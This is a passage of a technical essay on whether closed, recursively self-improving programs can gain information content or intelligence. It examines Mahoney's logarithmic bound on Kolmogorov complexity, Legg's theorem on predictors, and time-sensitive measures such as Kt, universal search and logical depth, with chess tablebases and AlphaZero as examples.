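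McCabe pointed out that the theorem behind the flat claim limits the complexity of a function's output to at most the sum of the complexities of the function and its input, plus a small constant. The flat claim omits this constant. The constant hardly matters over a single step, but over endlessly many steps it allows complexity to grow without limit.

We can know that some descendant has passed a given level of information content without being able to prove which one. De Blanc's argument doesn't identify the first copy to do so, and for high enough levels no proof can. Gregory Chaitin showed that for any consistent set of axioms, there is a level k for which the axioms can't prove that any particular string contains more than k bits of information. Otherwise a short program could search all possible proofs for such a fact and print the string, which leads to the same contradiction as a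 program that computes K. As Bédard illustrates, if the standard axioms of mathematics have a complexity of about 5,000 bits, then the overwhelming majority of 6,000-bit strings have more information than that, but the axioms don't prove this for any of them.

### How much growth is unavoidable

The same kind of counting gives a minimum rate. Take the first n programs of a sequence with no repeats, and let k be log n rounded down. At most 2ᵏ − 1 programs are shorter than k bits, which is fewer than n, so they cannot print all n programs. At least one of the n therefore has an information content of k bits or more. For example, the largest K among the first million programs is at least 19.

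Most of the programs come close to this level. A theorem in *Kolmogorov Complexity* implies that more than half of the first n programs have at least k − 1 bits and that more than 99.9% have at least k − 10. According to *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015), the number of strings with an information content of at most k bits is 2ᵏ, up to a bounded factor. That is enough for about 2ᵏ different programs, so counting alone cannot give a much higher minimum.

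An improving sequence never repeats a program under the eventual reading of Mahoney's definition, which rules out cycles. Even without that reading, each program in a closed process determines its successor, so a sequence that repeats a program enters a loop and K takes only finitely many values. If the sequence never repeats a program, the largest K so far eventually passes every level.

In sequences that never repeat, the largest K so far therefore grows as the logarithm of the generation number. Under the convention that lets the machine detect the end of its program, the largest K up to generation n is at least log n rounded down and at most log n plus a constant. De Blanc's copies reach this rate by changing a model number.

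The constant in the lower bound can be large, however. A seed with 8,000,000 bits satisfies the bound by itself until n reaches about 2 to the power 8,000,000. Until then, later programs need not contain more information than the seed, and they might contain far less. The step-by-step argument limits how fast K can rise, but not how fast it can fall. If the seed includes a megabyte of random data that it never uses, and it writes a successor without that data, the information content falls by nearly eight million bits in one step.

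### Why the information content goes down as well as up

Even when no program discards anything, K(Pₙ) does not rise steadily. The reason is that the proof can be reversed to compute n from P₁ and Pₙ. A short routine can run the sequence from P₁, count the programs, and stop when Pₙ first appears, at which point the count is n. K(n) is therefore at most K(Pₙ) + K(P₁) plus a constant.

Together with the original bound, this means that K(Pₙ) and K(n) differ by at most a fixed amount for every n. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove this for computable systems in general, and the fixed amount depends on the rule and the starting state. In Mahoney's model, a program's information content therefore rises and falls with that of its generation number, and some very large numbers contain very little information.

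Some very large numbers have short descriptions. In binary, 2 to the power 2²⁰ is a 1 followed by 1,048,576 zeros. Most numbers of that size have no description much shorter than a million bits, but this one can be described with the number 20, which has five binary digits, and an instruction to raise 2 to a power twice.

Suppose de Blanc's first machine has 500 bits, as before. The copy with model number 2 to the power 2²⁰ may need a few hundred bits for the seed, the routine and the short description of n. More than 99.9% of the copies up to that point have at least 1,048,566 bits, so this copy contains less than a thousandth of the information in nearly every machine before it. With a one-megabyte seed, the dip would be this clear only at a later copy, for instance number 2 to the power 2³⁰, when most earlier programs contain more than a billion bits.

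In the sequence of programs that print t + i, the program at the bottom of such a dip still outscores every predecessor on long enough runs, so K can fall without performance falling.

When the programs differ only in a model number, information content changes slowly on either side of a dip. *Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that K(n) and K(n + h) differ by at most about 2 log h plus a constant, since a program that prints n needs only a short extension to add h. A million generations after the bottom of a dip, the information content has therefore risen by at most about 40 bits plus the constant.

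The information content of n falls far below log n for infinitely many numbers n. Bédard gives the example of towers of twos, in which each 2 is the exponent of the one below it. A tower of four is 65,536, and a tower of five is 2 to the power 65,536, which has almost 20,000 decimal digits. A program can print a tower of any height k given only k, so the tower's information content is at most log k plus a constant.

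K(n) falls infinitely often below any computable function that never decreases and has no upper limit, however slowly that function grows. But only finitely many numbers have K(n) below any fixed level, so K(n) eventually stays above each level. The minimum of K over all numbers from n onward therefore grows without limit as n increases, but more slowly than any such computable function.

These dips also affect an objection about how time is measured. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues note that growth of order log t is very slow and that people often treat it as insignificant, but they reply that one second of real time may correspond to an exponential number of steps in the model. Suppose a sequence accelerates so that it reaches generation 2ˢ after s seconds. After 1,000 seconds, the generation number n has 1,001 binary digits, and the largest information content so far could be about 1,000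 bits above the seed's, which would be steady growth when measured in seconds.

The program that appears at exactly 1,000 seconds is number 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and we can specify it with the number 1,000, which takes 16 bits in a code that marks where the number ends. Its information content therefore exceeds the seed's by at most 16 bits plus a constant. Someone who checked the sequence once a second would see only programs with unusually little information and miss the ones with more that appeared between checks. The same is true of any schedule that a program can compute.

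### Assumptions the proof does not use

The proof needs a seed of finite length, a fixed deterministic rule, no input after the start, and programs that halt on −1. It uses none of the following parts of Mahoney's model:

- **The goal function.** The routine never computes a score, so G can be useless, or even uncomputable, without affecting the bound.
- **The improvement condition.** The routine runs each program on −1 and never compares a program with its successor. The misprint in the published definition therefore has no effect on the upper bound, whichever repair is correct.
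- **Running time.** The routine waits as long as necessary. If each program took a billion years to write its successor, the routine would need nearly a million billion years to print the millionth program, and the bound on that program's information content would be the same.

Nor does the proof require a program to modify itself, since the routine never changes its own instructions. This fits Denis's view of self-rewriting.

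The bound also holds for a sequence of programs that gets worse. Let program i print t divided by i, rounded down, and let it output program i + 1 when given −1. If the goal is to print large numbers, each successor does worse than its parent on every run long enough for their rounded outputs to differ. All the programs are different, so their information content stays within a fixed number of bits of K(n), as it does for the improving programs that print t + i.

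## Whether information content measures intelligence

Mahoney's theorem does not mention intelligence, so anyone who wants to use it against self-improving AI has to add further premises. In full, the argument is:

1. In a closed process, the information content of the nth program exceeds that of the seed by at most about log n bits.
2. A program's intelligence or knowledge rises only with its information content.
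3. Real self-improving systems are closed processes.
4. Therefore real self-improving systems gain very little intelligence or knowledge.

Premise 1 is the theorem, and premise 3 is a factual claim about how people would build and run such systems. Premise 2 has to connect the length of a description with what a program can do, and most of the disagreement about the theorem's importance is about that premise.

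### From a small gain to no gain

Yampolskiy concludes that the bound allows only "a very limited amount of knowledge gain", but he doesn't defend the step from a limit on bits to a limit on knowledge.

Mahoney later made a stronger claim in a message to a mailing list on artificial general intelligence. Citing the manuscript, he wrote that he had shown self-improvement in a closed environment to be impossible. The message probably dates from around 2018, since it sums up twenty years of his research and he began working on neural text compression in 1998.

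Mahoney's claim was part of an economic argument. He estimates that automating all human labour would cost about a quadrillion dollars. In *The Future of AI* (2025), he explains that most of this would go on collecting what people know, which amounts to about a gigabit per person and can be collected no faster than they can speak or type. An AI that improved itself in isolation might avoid this cost, so he needed a reason to think it couldn't.

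The model's definitions allow self-improving programs, such as the one that prints t + i, so the model does not show that closed self-improvement is impossible. In his 2025 essay, Mahoney writes that he showed that "even very simple programs can recursively self improve". This is consistent with the impossibility claim in his mailing-list message only if the message uses "self-improvement" for something more demanding than the definitions do, such as a large gain in intelligence. In that case the claim depends on premise 2 as well as on the proof.

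### Facts that a program cannot work out

For some kinds of knowledge, premise 2 is true. Suppose someone flips a coin a million times, and a program can correctly report how any given flip landed. Adding a short loop that runs it on every flip gives a program that prints the whole record. The record almost certainly has no description much shorter than a million bits, so the original program must contain about a million bits. If the seed contains nothing about the flips, its nth successor can reliably report only about log n of them.

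Much of what people know is like this, including their friends' names, their own preferences and where they left their keys. Suppose a stranger knows a gigabit of such facts, none of which follow from anything in the seed. A closed process could not reproduce them all until the generation number had about a billion binary digits. This is a good reason to think an isolated AI could not replace the collecting Mahoney has in mind.

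Other knowledge adds almost nothing to K, because it follows from what a program already contains. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, and a short program determines every digit of π. Mathematics and chess consist largely of working out such consequences. A closed process can gain any amount of this knowledge without exceeding the bound, so Yampolskiy's conclusion holds only for facts that are independent of the seed.

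### Legg's theorem about predictors

The best mathematical support for premise 2 comes from *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018), which first appeared as a technical report in 2006. In it, Shane Legg proved that a program able to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself have about that complexity.

The sequences are infinite strings of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A sequence's complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a sequence and guesses the next symbol. It "can learn to predict" a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Legg allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and does not require that anyone be able to tell when a predictor has made its last mistake.

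This is a lenient standard. Suppose a sequence begins with a gigabyte of coin flips and continues with zeros forever. A predictor that always guesses 0 gets about half of the eight billion flips wrong but makes no mistakes after that, so it learns the sequence. The sequence has a complexity of about eight billion bits, while the predictor is a very simple program. Mahoney once cited Legg's paper as proof that an agent cannot predict a system with greater algorithmic complexity than its own, but this example shows that the claim is too strong.

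A predictor that has to learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity cannot be so simple. Legg proves this by constructing, for any predictor, a sequence on which it is always wrong:

1. Run the predictor on the empty string and make the first symbol the opposite of its guess.
2. Show it that symbol and make the second symbol the opposite of its next guess.
3. Continue in the same way forever.

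For the predictor that always guesses 0, this produces 1111… For one that starts with 0 and then always guesses a repeat of the last symbol, it produces 1010…

A program can generate the sequence that contradicts a predictor's every guess if it contains the predictor and a short routine that reverses each guess. The sequence is therefore at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, this sequence must have a complexity of more than n bits, because the predictor fails on it. The predictor's own complexity must then be at least n bits, minus a constant.

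Legg also shows that predictors of about this size exist. Let h be the number of programs of n bits or fewer that generate endless sequences rather than getting stuck or stopping. A predictor with h built in can run all the short programs side by side and wait until h of them have produced enough symbols. It then predicts the next symbol using one whose output matches the sequence so far. Once the sequence is long enough, only the h endless programs produce enough symbols, and the predictor settles on a correct one. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of n bits or fewer, so h takes about n + 1 bits to write, plus a little to mark where it ends. For n = 1,000, the predictor needs about 1,020 bits plus a constant.

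Legg extends the result to reinforcement learners, which are programs that choose actions to obtain rewards. These programs have to predict which actions will bring rewards, so very powerful ones must also be complex.

### Combining the two theorems

If we measure a predictor's intelligence by the largest n for which it learns every sequence of up to n bits, as Legg's theorem suggests, premise 2 holds in a limited form. This n cannot exceed the predictor's information content by more than a constant, and Mahoney's theorem limits that information content. With a seed of 8,000,000 bits, n cannot exceed 8,000,028 plus a constant for any predictor in the first million generations.

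Legg adapts Chaitin's argument about unprovable information content to strong predictors. Consider a program that searches all possible proofs for one showing that some predictor has a reach of at least n, then prints that predictor. The program's length grows only as log n, but the predictor must contain about n bits. Beyond some value of n, therefore, no such proofs exist, although such predictors do exist. Legg estimates that this value is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and machine.

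However, the combined theorems only set an upper limit on reach, and the seed may start far below it. A seed with eight million bits might have a reach of 50 because most of its information doesn't help it predict, or because the program uses the information poorly. Its successors could then improve a great deal by using the same information better.

The theorem also depends on sequences that nobody could compute in practice. Legg describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program computes the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of n bits or fewer for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It keeps the programs whose output fits the symbols so far and uses the first of them on a fixed list to predict the next symbol. The predictor's length does not depend on the sequence. Legg shows that a larger time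 limit, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, would also work.

So if the world produces only sequences that are feasible to compute, one short program can eventually learn to predict them all, and high complexity is not necessary. This predictor is useless in practice, since after only 30 symbols it has to run about two billion programs for about two billion steps each. Legg notes that the theorem can take computing time into account, because reversing a guess takes very little computation. Powerful predictors must then be complex by a measure that includes computing time. But Mahoney's bound does not apply to that measure, since its proof puts no limit on how long a program runs.

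Legg's theorem also does not address how quickly a predictor learns or how well it does if it fails on some sequences. A program that predicts nearly everything anyone cares about but fails on one obscure sequence of ten bits has a reach below ten. Legg suggests restricting both the sequences and the predictors and studying how fast the predictors learn, but says this would make the analysis much harder.

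### Predicting text

Mahoney gave his own argument for connecting intelligence with prediction in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, a 1999 conference paper. He compared answering the question "What are roses?" with completing "Roses are ___". Both seem to require the same knowledge of the world. A judge could ask the question in a Turing test, which a machine passes if the judge cannot tell it from a person by exchanging text.

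A compressor can use such predictions to shorten files. Encoding the next symbol takes one bit if the program gave it a probability of 1/2, and three bits if the probability was 1/8. Better predictions produce smaller files, and the files are smallest on average when the program's probabilities match those of the language. Mahoney argues in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (last updated in 2009) that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test.

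Mahoney applies this idea in his public *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which ranks programs by how small they can make the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The total includes the size of the decompression program, because otherwise a contestant could put the whole text into the decompressor and submit an empty file.

This scoring does not fit premise 2 well. A decompressor and its compressed file together form a program that prints the text, so their total size is an upper limit on the text's K, and the contestant with the lowest limit wins. Adding information to the decompressor improves the score only if it saves more bits in the compressed file than it takes up. Some information does, such as the dictionaries that the leading programs used around 2018, which grouped words by grammatical role and put "monday" near "tuesday". But if two programs compress the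 text to the same size, the one with the smaller decompressor ranks higher.

Mahoney had also suggested a similar task for self-improving agents. In his mailing-list reply of June 2008, he listed possible tests that are hard to pass but easy to check, including finding a smaller program that prints a particular snapshot of Wikipedia. An agent that kept succeeding would produce shorter and shorter programs.

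Mahoney concluded from tests of thousands of versions of about 200 compression programs that intelligence grows as the logarithm of computing time and memory. He cautioned that by intelligence he meant the accuracy of text prediction, and that not everyone accepts the Turing test as a measure of general intelligence, since it leaves out vision, music and robotics. He also noted that his tests covered only the range from a few bytes of memory to 32 gigabytes and from one operation per byte of text to a million.

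Mahoney estimated that the part of the human brain that processes language has about 10¹³ bits of memory and performs about 10¹⁴ operations per character. His largest tests therefore fell short of these estimates by a factor of about 40 in memory and about a hundred million in computing.

This result resembles the O(log n) bound, but the two logarithms are unrelated. The theorem concerns the number of rewrites, while the compression result concerns the resources a program uses. If anything, the compression result counts against premise 2. The same compressor can predict better with more memory and time, and specifying the larger amounts takes only a few digits in its settings. It becomes more intelligent by Mahoney's measure, although its information content hardly changes.

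### Whether a better predictor must be more complex

The Twitter user atroyn used premise 2 to argue that self-improvement is impossible. In atroyn's view, intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the world from available information. A more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity, so it must be more complex. Self-improvement would therefore require a program to output one with a higher K, which atroyn considered contradictory.

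The last step contains the same mistake as Mahoney's original objection, because a program can output one slightly more complex than itself. In *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* (June 2023), the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil accepted that step and disputed premise 2 instead. DaemonicSigil therefore conceded slightly too much, but this doesn't affect the reply's main point.

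To support premise 2, atroyn argues that no simpler program can predict the world as well as the first program does, because K was supposed to be the minimum for that level of intelligence. This confuses two minimums. The K of a program's behaviour is the length of the shortest program that makes exactly the same predictions, including the wrong ones. The shortest program that *predicts equally well* may make different mistakes and be far shorter.

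A commenter on the post gives the example of predicting the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. Another calculates a parabola from just the ball's starting position, its starting velocity and the Moon's gravity, and is more accurate between the measured points. The commenter also mentions a program that uses several megabytes of incorrect data in its predictions. This data can raise the program's K while making its predictions worse.

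DaemonicSigil makes the point more generally. An ideal reasoner could start from a fixed rule that gives simpler explanations of the evidence a higher initial probability, and then update on what it observes. That rule takes little code, whereas fully describing the mistakes a flawed reasoner makes in particular situations can require any amount of information.

The ideal rule in DaemonicSigil's reply is Solomonoff's, which no program can fully carry out, and the reply mentions the need for an approximation only in passing. Legg's theorem limits how far the reply applies, because it shows that no short, computable approximation can learn every sequence up to a high complexity. The reply still succeeds, because atroyn's argument depends on *every* better predictor being more complex, and the Moon example is a counterexample.

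Another commenter suggested a more charitable reading of atroyn, in which the first program is already the shortest one at its level of accuracy. A better program then cannot be shorter, since it would also reach the first program's level of accuracy. It could be the same length, or longer by at most the constant that a single step allows. Someone else pointed out that a seed program written by people is very unlikely to be the shortest at its level, and its first successor might not be either. Atroyn's argument therefore has little bearing on the early generations, which have the most room to improve without adding information.

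### A billion computers

McCabe accepted de Blanc's counterexample but thought the whole discussion of K missed the point. He wrote that a billion PCs probably have a K within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC's, though their usefulness and potential thinking capacity differ by much more.

If the computers are identical, the difference in K is tiny. We can describe a billion copies by describing one and adding the number one billion, which takes 38 bits. McCabe's looser estimate allows for differences between real machines.

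One reply is that Mahoney's model contains only one computer. A program on the machine L could imitate a billion PCs, but it would need about a billion times as many steps. The extra computers therefore amount to extra running time, and the model already lets t be as large as we like. This reply defends the model but not premise 2, because if a billion computers can solve problems that one computer cannot solve in time, capability has risen while K has hardly changed.

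A defender of premise 2 could say that the billion copies know no more than one does. That is true of facts like the coin flips, at least until the copies start making their own observations. But this defense limits premise 2 to stored facts, and the premise would then no longer support the conclusion that self-improving systems gain little intelligence.

### Higher scores with less information

Premise 2 also conflicts with Mahoney's own model. The goal function G measures how well a program does, and it can rank programs differently from K. Some programs that print t + i have a far lower K than almost all their predecessors, yet outscore all of them on long enough runs. If K measured intelligence, these programs would be far less intelligent than almost all the programs they outscore.

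Premise 2 could be weakened to say only that K sets an upper limit on a program's score, even if many programs with k bits score much lower. Legg's theorem gives a limit of this kind for reach. The programs that print t + i also have a limit, since only finitely many of them have k bits or fewer and one of those has the largest i. But this limit is so high that it restricts almost nothing. A few hundred bits are enough for an i with more than a million binary digits, and the largest possible i grows faster than any computable function of k.

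A small gain in information can produce a small or large gain in performance, depending on the goal. If the goal is to recall independent facts, the gain is small because each new fact requires new bits, but a program meant to print large numbers can improve greatly, since a few bits can specify an enormous number. Mahoney's definitions allow both kinds of goal.

### How much a bit is worth

Even if intelligence rose only with information content, concluding that it rises "very little" would require a scale relating the two. The table compares a scale on which each extra bit adds one point to a program's capability with one on which each extra bit doubles it. Both cases assume that information content grows as fast as the bound allows, leaving out constants and end markers.

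| Generation n | Extra bits | If each bit adds one point | If each bit doubles capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | about 10 | 10 points | 1,000 times the seed's |
| 1 million | about 20 | 20 points | 1 million times the seed's |
| 1 billion | about 30 | 30 points | 1 billion times the seed's |

If each bit doubles capability, log n bits multiply it by 2 to the power log n, which is n, so capability grows in proportion to the number of generations. The imagined machine that had been rewriting itself since the Big Bang could have multiplied its capability by about 4 × 10³⁵ with fewer than 120 extra bits. If each bit multiplied capability by ten, growth would be faster than n³.

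Legg's theorem can support measuring capability either by a predictor's reach in bits or by the number of programs whose sequences it has to learn. Over n generations, reach can rise by only about log n bits. But each extra bit roughly doubles the number of programs, from about 2ᵏ⁺¹ to about 2ᵏ⁺² when reach goes from k to k + 1, so the limit on that number grows roughly in proportion to n.

Mahoney's definitions use only the order of the scores, so they can't settle whether each extra bit of information doubles capability or adds one point to it. A reasonable objection to both assumptions is that the extra bit might record a coin flip that never matters to anyone. Counting programs is also a poor measure of capability, since many programs generate the same sequence or never produce an endless one, and most of the rest would be of no practical interest.

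The choice of scale also matters for text prediction. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* treats the test as a statistical problem in which the judge gathers evidence from the text. The reducible part of a language model's prediction error is what remains after subtracting the unpredictability of the language itself. Under assumptions the essay considers reasonable, halving this part should double the time the model can survive the test.

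Suppose the judge needs ten bits of evidence to identify the model, and each character provides as many bits as the model's reducible error. If the error falls in equal steps from 0.4 bits per character to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the judge identifies it after about 25, 33, 50 and 100 characters. The same progress therefore looks steady when measured by error but accelerating when measured by conversation length.

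## What changes when running time counts

Mahoney's definition of improvement compares programs under a limit of t steps, so a program that answers sooner can score higher. But K, the measure of a program's information content, ignores running time, so a program can become enormously faster while its K hardly changes.

### A chess table with almost no information

An endgame table lists the result of perfect play for every chess position with a given number of pieces. A program builds the table backwards. It finds all the checkmates, then the positions from which a player can force checkmate in one move, then in two, and so on until it finds no more. It needs only the rules of chess and this procedure.

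The Syzygy tables cover every position with up to seven pieces. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, reports that there are about 424 trillion seven-piece positions and that the tables take up 18.4 terabytes. Computing them took five months on two machines, one with 384 processor threads.

Suppose a 100-kilobyte seed program contains the generator and, when given −1, outputs a successor containing the whole table. The successor is 184 million times as long as the seed. But a short routine can print the successor by running the seed, so the successor's K is at most the seed's K plus a constant.

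Mahoney's definitions can count this as an improvement, for example if the goal is to list correct results for as many positions as possible, and the list continues to more pieces and larger boards so that no program can complete it. Every run starts afresh, so the seed has to rebuild the first table before it can start the next one, while the successor starts with 424 trillion results already in place.

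The same site now has tables for some eight-piece endings, those in which a white pawn and a black pawn stand in each other's way. Lichess' *Op1* describes how 63 tebibytes of data got from the United States to Europe. The people involved posted three hard drives in a box, then spent two weeks uploading the contents. The program that generated the tables would fit in an email, and measured by K, the drives contained hardly more information. But if the recipients had been sent only the program, they would have had to repeat the whole computation. With the finished table, a server finds a result by searching an index and reading one compressed block, or two if the position is a draw.

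A full set of eight-piece tables would be far larger. Ronald de Man, who originally wrote the Syzygy generator, estimated 1.5 to 2 petabytes in May 2026, posting as syzygy in the discussion *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*. His new program can produce such tables on ordinary hardware, and it computed one of them, four knights against two rooks, in 5 hours and 40 minutes. By the end of the discussion he considered storage the real problem and asked "who wants to host 2 PB of data".

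Chess programmers already trade size against speed. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues, in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, found that Syzygy was the most compact format they compared and the slowest to query. The generator is an extreme case of the same trade, since it is tiny but takes months to give its first answer, and K measures only its size.

### AlphaZero before and after training

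*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* mentions only in passing that K ignores running time. In a comment on the post, the researcher Steven Byrnes made this his main objection to atroyn's argument. His example was AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero after one game of self-play and AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games have essentially the same K, because their source code differs only in the four or so characters that set the number of games. Yet the second is much better at Go if you want to play now rather than wait for 10²⁰ games to finish.

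This comparison assumes that the random choices in training come from a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output looks random. Training then takes no outside input, so anyone with the source code can recreate the trained network exactly.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) describes the same gap in chess. The rules take a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is short, but AlphaZero's trained network has tens of millions of parameters. A short program can also play perfectly by following every line of play to the end and choosing the best move, though the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the board. K is therefore nearly the same for an untrained AlphaZero, a superhuman one and a perfect player.

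Another commenter summarized atroyn's argument as a question: if a machine can build only the machines it could simulate, why build them? The commenter answered that the built machine can run much faster than the simulated one. In the chess example, the seed can answer any question its successor can, but only after five months.

### What a generation is

Since n counts rewrites, one generation might take a second and the next a century. The amount of change in one rewrite is also arbitrary. A seed could run the whole sequence internally and output the millionth program directly, which would make that program generation 2. Or suppose each program that prints t + i doubles i in its successor instead of adding one. Generation 31 then has i = 2³⁰, which the original sequence reaches only after about a billion generations. The bound allows 9 bits more than the seed, plus a constant, for generation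 31, and 39 bits for the equivalent program in the original sequence. Both bounds are correct because 2³⁰, though large, has a short description.

Growth in n therefore doesn't measure how much programs improve per hour. However, the bound on plain K also holds if we count running steps instead of n, so after T steps the current program's K exceeds the seed's by at most about log T bits. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second could add about 72 bits in the first hour and one more in the second hour. We therefore need a measure other than K for what AlphaZero gains from its training.

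### Complexity within a time limit

The simplest change is to use *time-bounded complexity*, Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps.

Suppose each of the 384 threads that generated the chess table ran three billion steps a second. Five months of work would then be roughly 10¹⁹ steps. Under a limit of 10¹⁵ steps, the generator is too slow to count as a description, but a program that contains the table and copies it out is fast enough, because the table has only about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ bits. The successor's complexity can therefore be as high as 147 trillion bits, whereas plain K is at most 800,000 bits plus a constant. It can't be much higher, since copying always works if there is time to print the table. It may be lower, because nobody has ruled out a short program that builds the table ten thousand times faster.

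Mahoney's bound fails here because the loop in its proof describes Pₙ only if the loop finishes in time. We can construct a closed process in which time-bounded complexity does rise to the full length of the program, apart from a fixed amount:

1. Let xₙ be the first string of n bits that no program shorter than n bits can print within n³ steps. There is always one, because there are more strings of n bits than programs shorter than n bits.
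2. Let Pₙ be a fixed template with xₙ stored in it.
3. When given −1, Pₙ runs every program of n bits or fewer for (n + 1)³ steps each, finds xₙ₊₁, and prints the template with xₙ₊₁ stored in it.

A program that printed Pₙ quickly could print xₙ with a few more instructions. With a limit slightly below n³ steps, the time-bounded complexity of Pₙ is therefore at least n bits minus a constant. At generation 1,000,000, this complexity is about a million bits, while K, which has no time limit, exceeds the seed's by at most 28 bits plus a constant. In practice the sequence would soon stall, because finding the 100-bit string requires testing about 10³⁰ programs.

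Unlike K, time-bounded complexity is computable, because we can run every program up to the length of x for t steps and see which ones print x. This takes far too long for all but tiny strings. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes that no efficient method can exist if there are secure one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on these functions.

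### Adding the logarithm of the time

A fixed deadline is arbitrary, since a description that misses it by one step doesn't count at all. Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, instead adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, and Kt(x) is the lowest total among programs that print x. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) motivates this by noting that a very short program is not much use if it runs for a million years before it answers.

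The loop from the original proof now gives a bound on Kt as well. If the process takes T steps in total to get from P₁ to Pₙ, then

Kt(Pₙ) ≤ |P₁| + log n + 2 log log n + log T + c

Here |P₁| is the full length of the seed. We use it instead of K(P₁) because unpacking a compressed seed might take a long time. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) states a similar inequality for any program and its output. That inequality includes the logarithm of the running time, which plain K does not include.

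Under Kt, T steps of work therefore add about log T bits. The five months of computation behind the chess table add about 64 bits. The successor of the 100-kilobyte seed has a Kt of at most about 800,064 bits plus a constant, although it contains 147 trillion bits of results that the seed would need months to produce. A million years on the machine that runs 10¹⁸ steps a second would add only about 105 bits.

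Growth per generation can be much faster. If each generation takes as long as all the earlier ones together, T doubles each time and the bound on Kt rises by more than one bit per generation. The bound then grows in proportion to n, though it is still logarithmic in time.

Kt adds one bit for each doubling of running time, but *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* points out that length and the logarithm of running time can be combined in other proportions. Levin's proportion is special because it makes Kt the logarithm of the time it takes to find an answer by trying every program.

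### Trying every program

Levin's *universal search* applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number, where anyone can multiply the proposed factors. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) outlines it as an iterative search based on Kt. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) describes a simpler version in which many programs advance together, one step at a time. Levin's version gives more time to shorter programs.

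The search proceeds in rounds. In round k, it runs every program of length l ≤ k for 2ᵏ⁻ˡ steps and checks its output. If no program is the beginning of another, Kraft's inequality limits the round to about 2ᵏ steps. Suppose the best solver has l bits and needs T steps, including the check. It succeeds in round l + log T, so the search finishes within a small factor of 2ˡ × T steps.

The factor 2ˡ depends on the solver but not on the size of the problem. Universal search therefore takes at most a constant times as long as the best factoring program, even one that nobody has discovered, for numbers of any size. The search is a short, fixed program. If we care only about how running time grows with the size of the problem, no self-improving sequence can beat it on problems of this kind.

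The table shows how large the constant is. It assumes that the best solver needs a microsecond.

| Length of the best solver | Slowdown | Time for universal search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 10⁶ | 1 second |
| 50 bits | about 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
| 100 bits | about 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

A hundred bits is less than 13 characters of text, and useful programs are usually much longer. So almost all noticeable improvement falls within the constant that theorists normally ignore. Once the search finds a 50-bit solver, it can output a successor that contains the solver and solves the next problem in a microsecond instead of 36 years. The successor's K is still at most a constant above the search program's.

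In the mailing-list message *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, Mahoney asked whether a simpler program could use brute-force computation to make up for having less knowledge. It can for problems with checkable answers, but each missing bit of the solver doubles the running time. Brute force cannot supply facts about the outside world, such as the results of past coin flips, unless the program already has a way to check them.

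### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed *logical depth* as a direct measure of the computational work needed to produce an object. He explains it in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps could be compressed by at least s bits. Any quick explanation of the object therefore contains at least s bits of unnecessary assumptions.

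A record of coin flips is shallow because the shortest program that produces it copies it out quickly. A million zeros are also shallow, because a short loop prints them quickly. The chess table would be deep. A program that copies it out is fast, but replacing the table inside it with the generator would shorten the program by more than 99.9%. The generator can hardly be compressed, but it takes about 10¹⁹ steps to run. If no other short program is much faster, the table is about 10¹⁹ steps deep.

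Bennett calls objects like the generator "ambitious", meaning that a computer given one as input runs for a long time before halting. Such an object determines the result of the computation but contains no evidence that the computation has been run. In the chess example, the seed is ambitious and its successor is deep, but K and Kt largely fail to capture this difference.

Under the slow-growth law for depth, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one. Bennett compares this to a flask of sterile nutrient, which will not quickly produce bacteria on its own. If someone adds a bacterium, bacteria multiply rapidly, but the flask's organised complexity changes little.

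In Mahoney's model, the law limits depth to roughly the amount of work done. The loop from the proof prints Pₙ in about T steps. If the loop starts from the shortest description of the seed, almost the only compressible part is the code for n, which is little more than log n bits long. At significance levels above that length, Pₙ cannot be deeper than about T steps plus the time to unpack the seed. Doubling the total work can therefore double the depth, but it adds only one bit to the bound on Kt.

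Bennett's thought experiment about evolution also applies to a closed process. If a pseudorandom generator had determined every chance event in the Earth's history, living things would have very low K but about the same depth as they do now.

A single figure for a program's depth can be misleading, because depth can change sharply with the amount of compressibility allowed. In *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013) consider the fastest program that outputs a given string and can itself be compressed by at most b bits. They prove that for some strings, raising b by one reduces the running time enormously, and that over an infinite sequence of such strings the drop grows faster than any computable function. *On the logical depth function* (2013) gives the depth at both extremes of b. At b = 0, it is the running time of the shortest program.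 When b is about the difference between the string's length and its K, the depth falls to around n log n steps for a string of n bits, because the program can then contain the string and copy it out.

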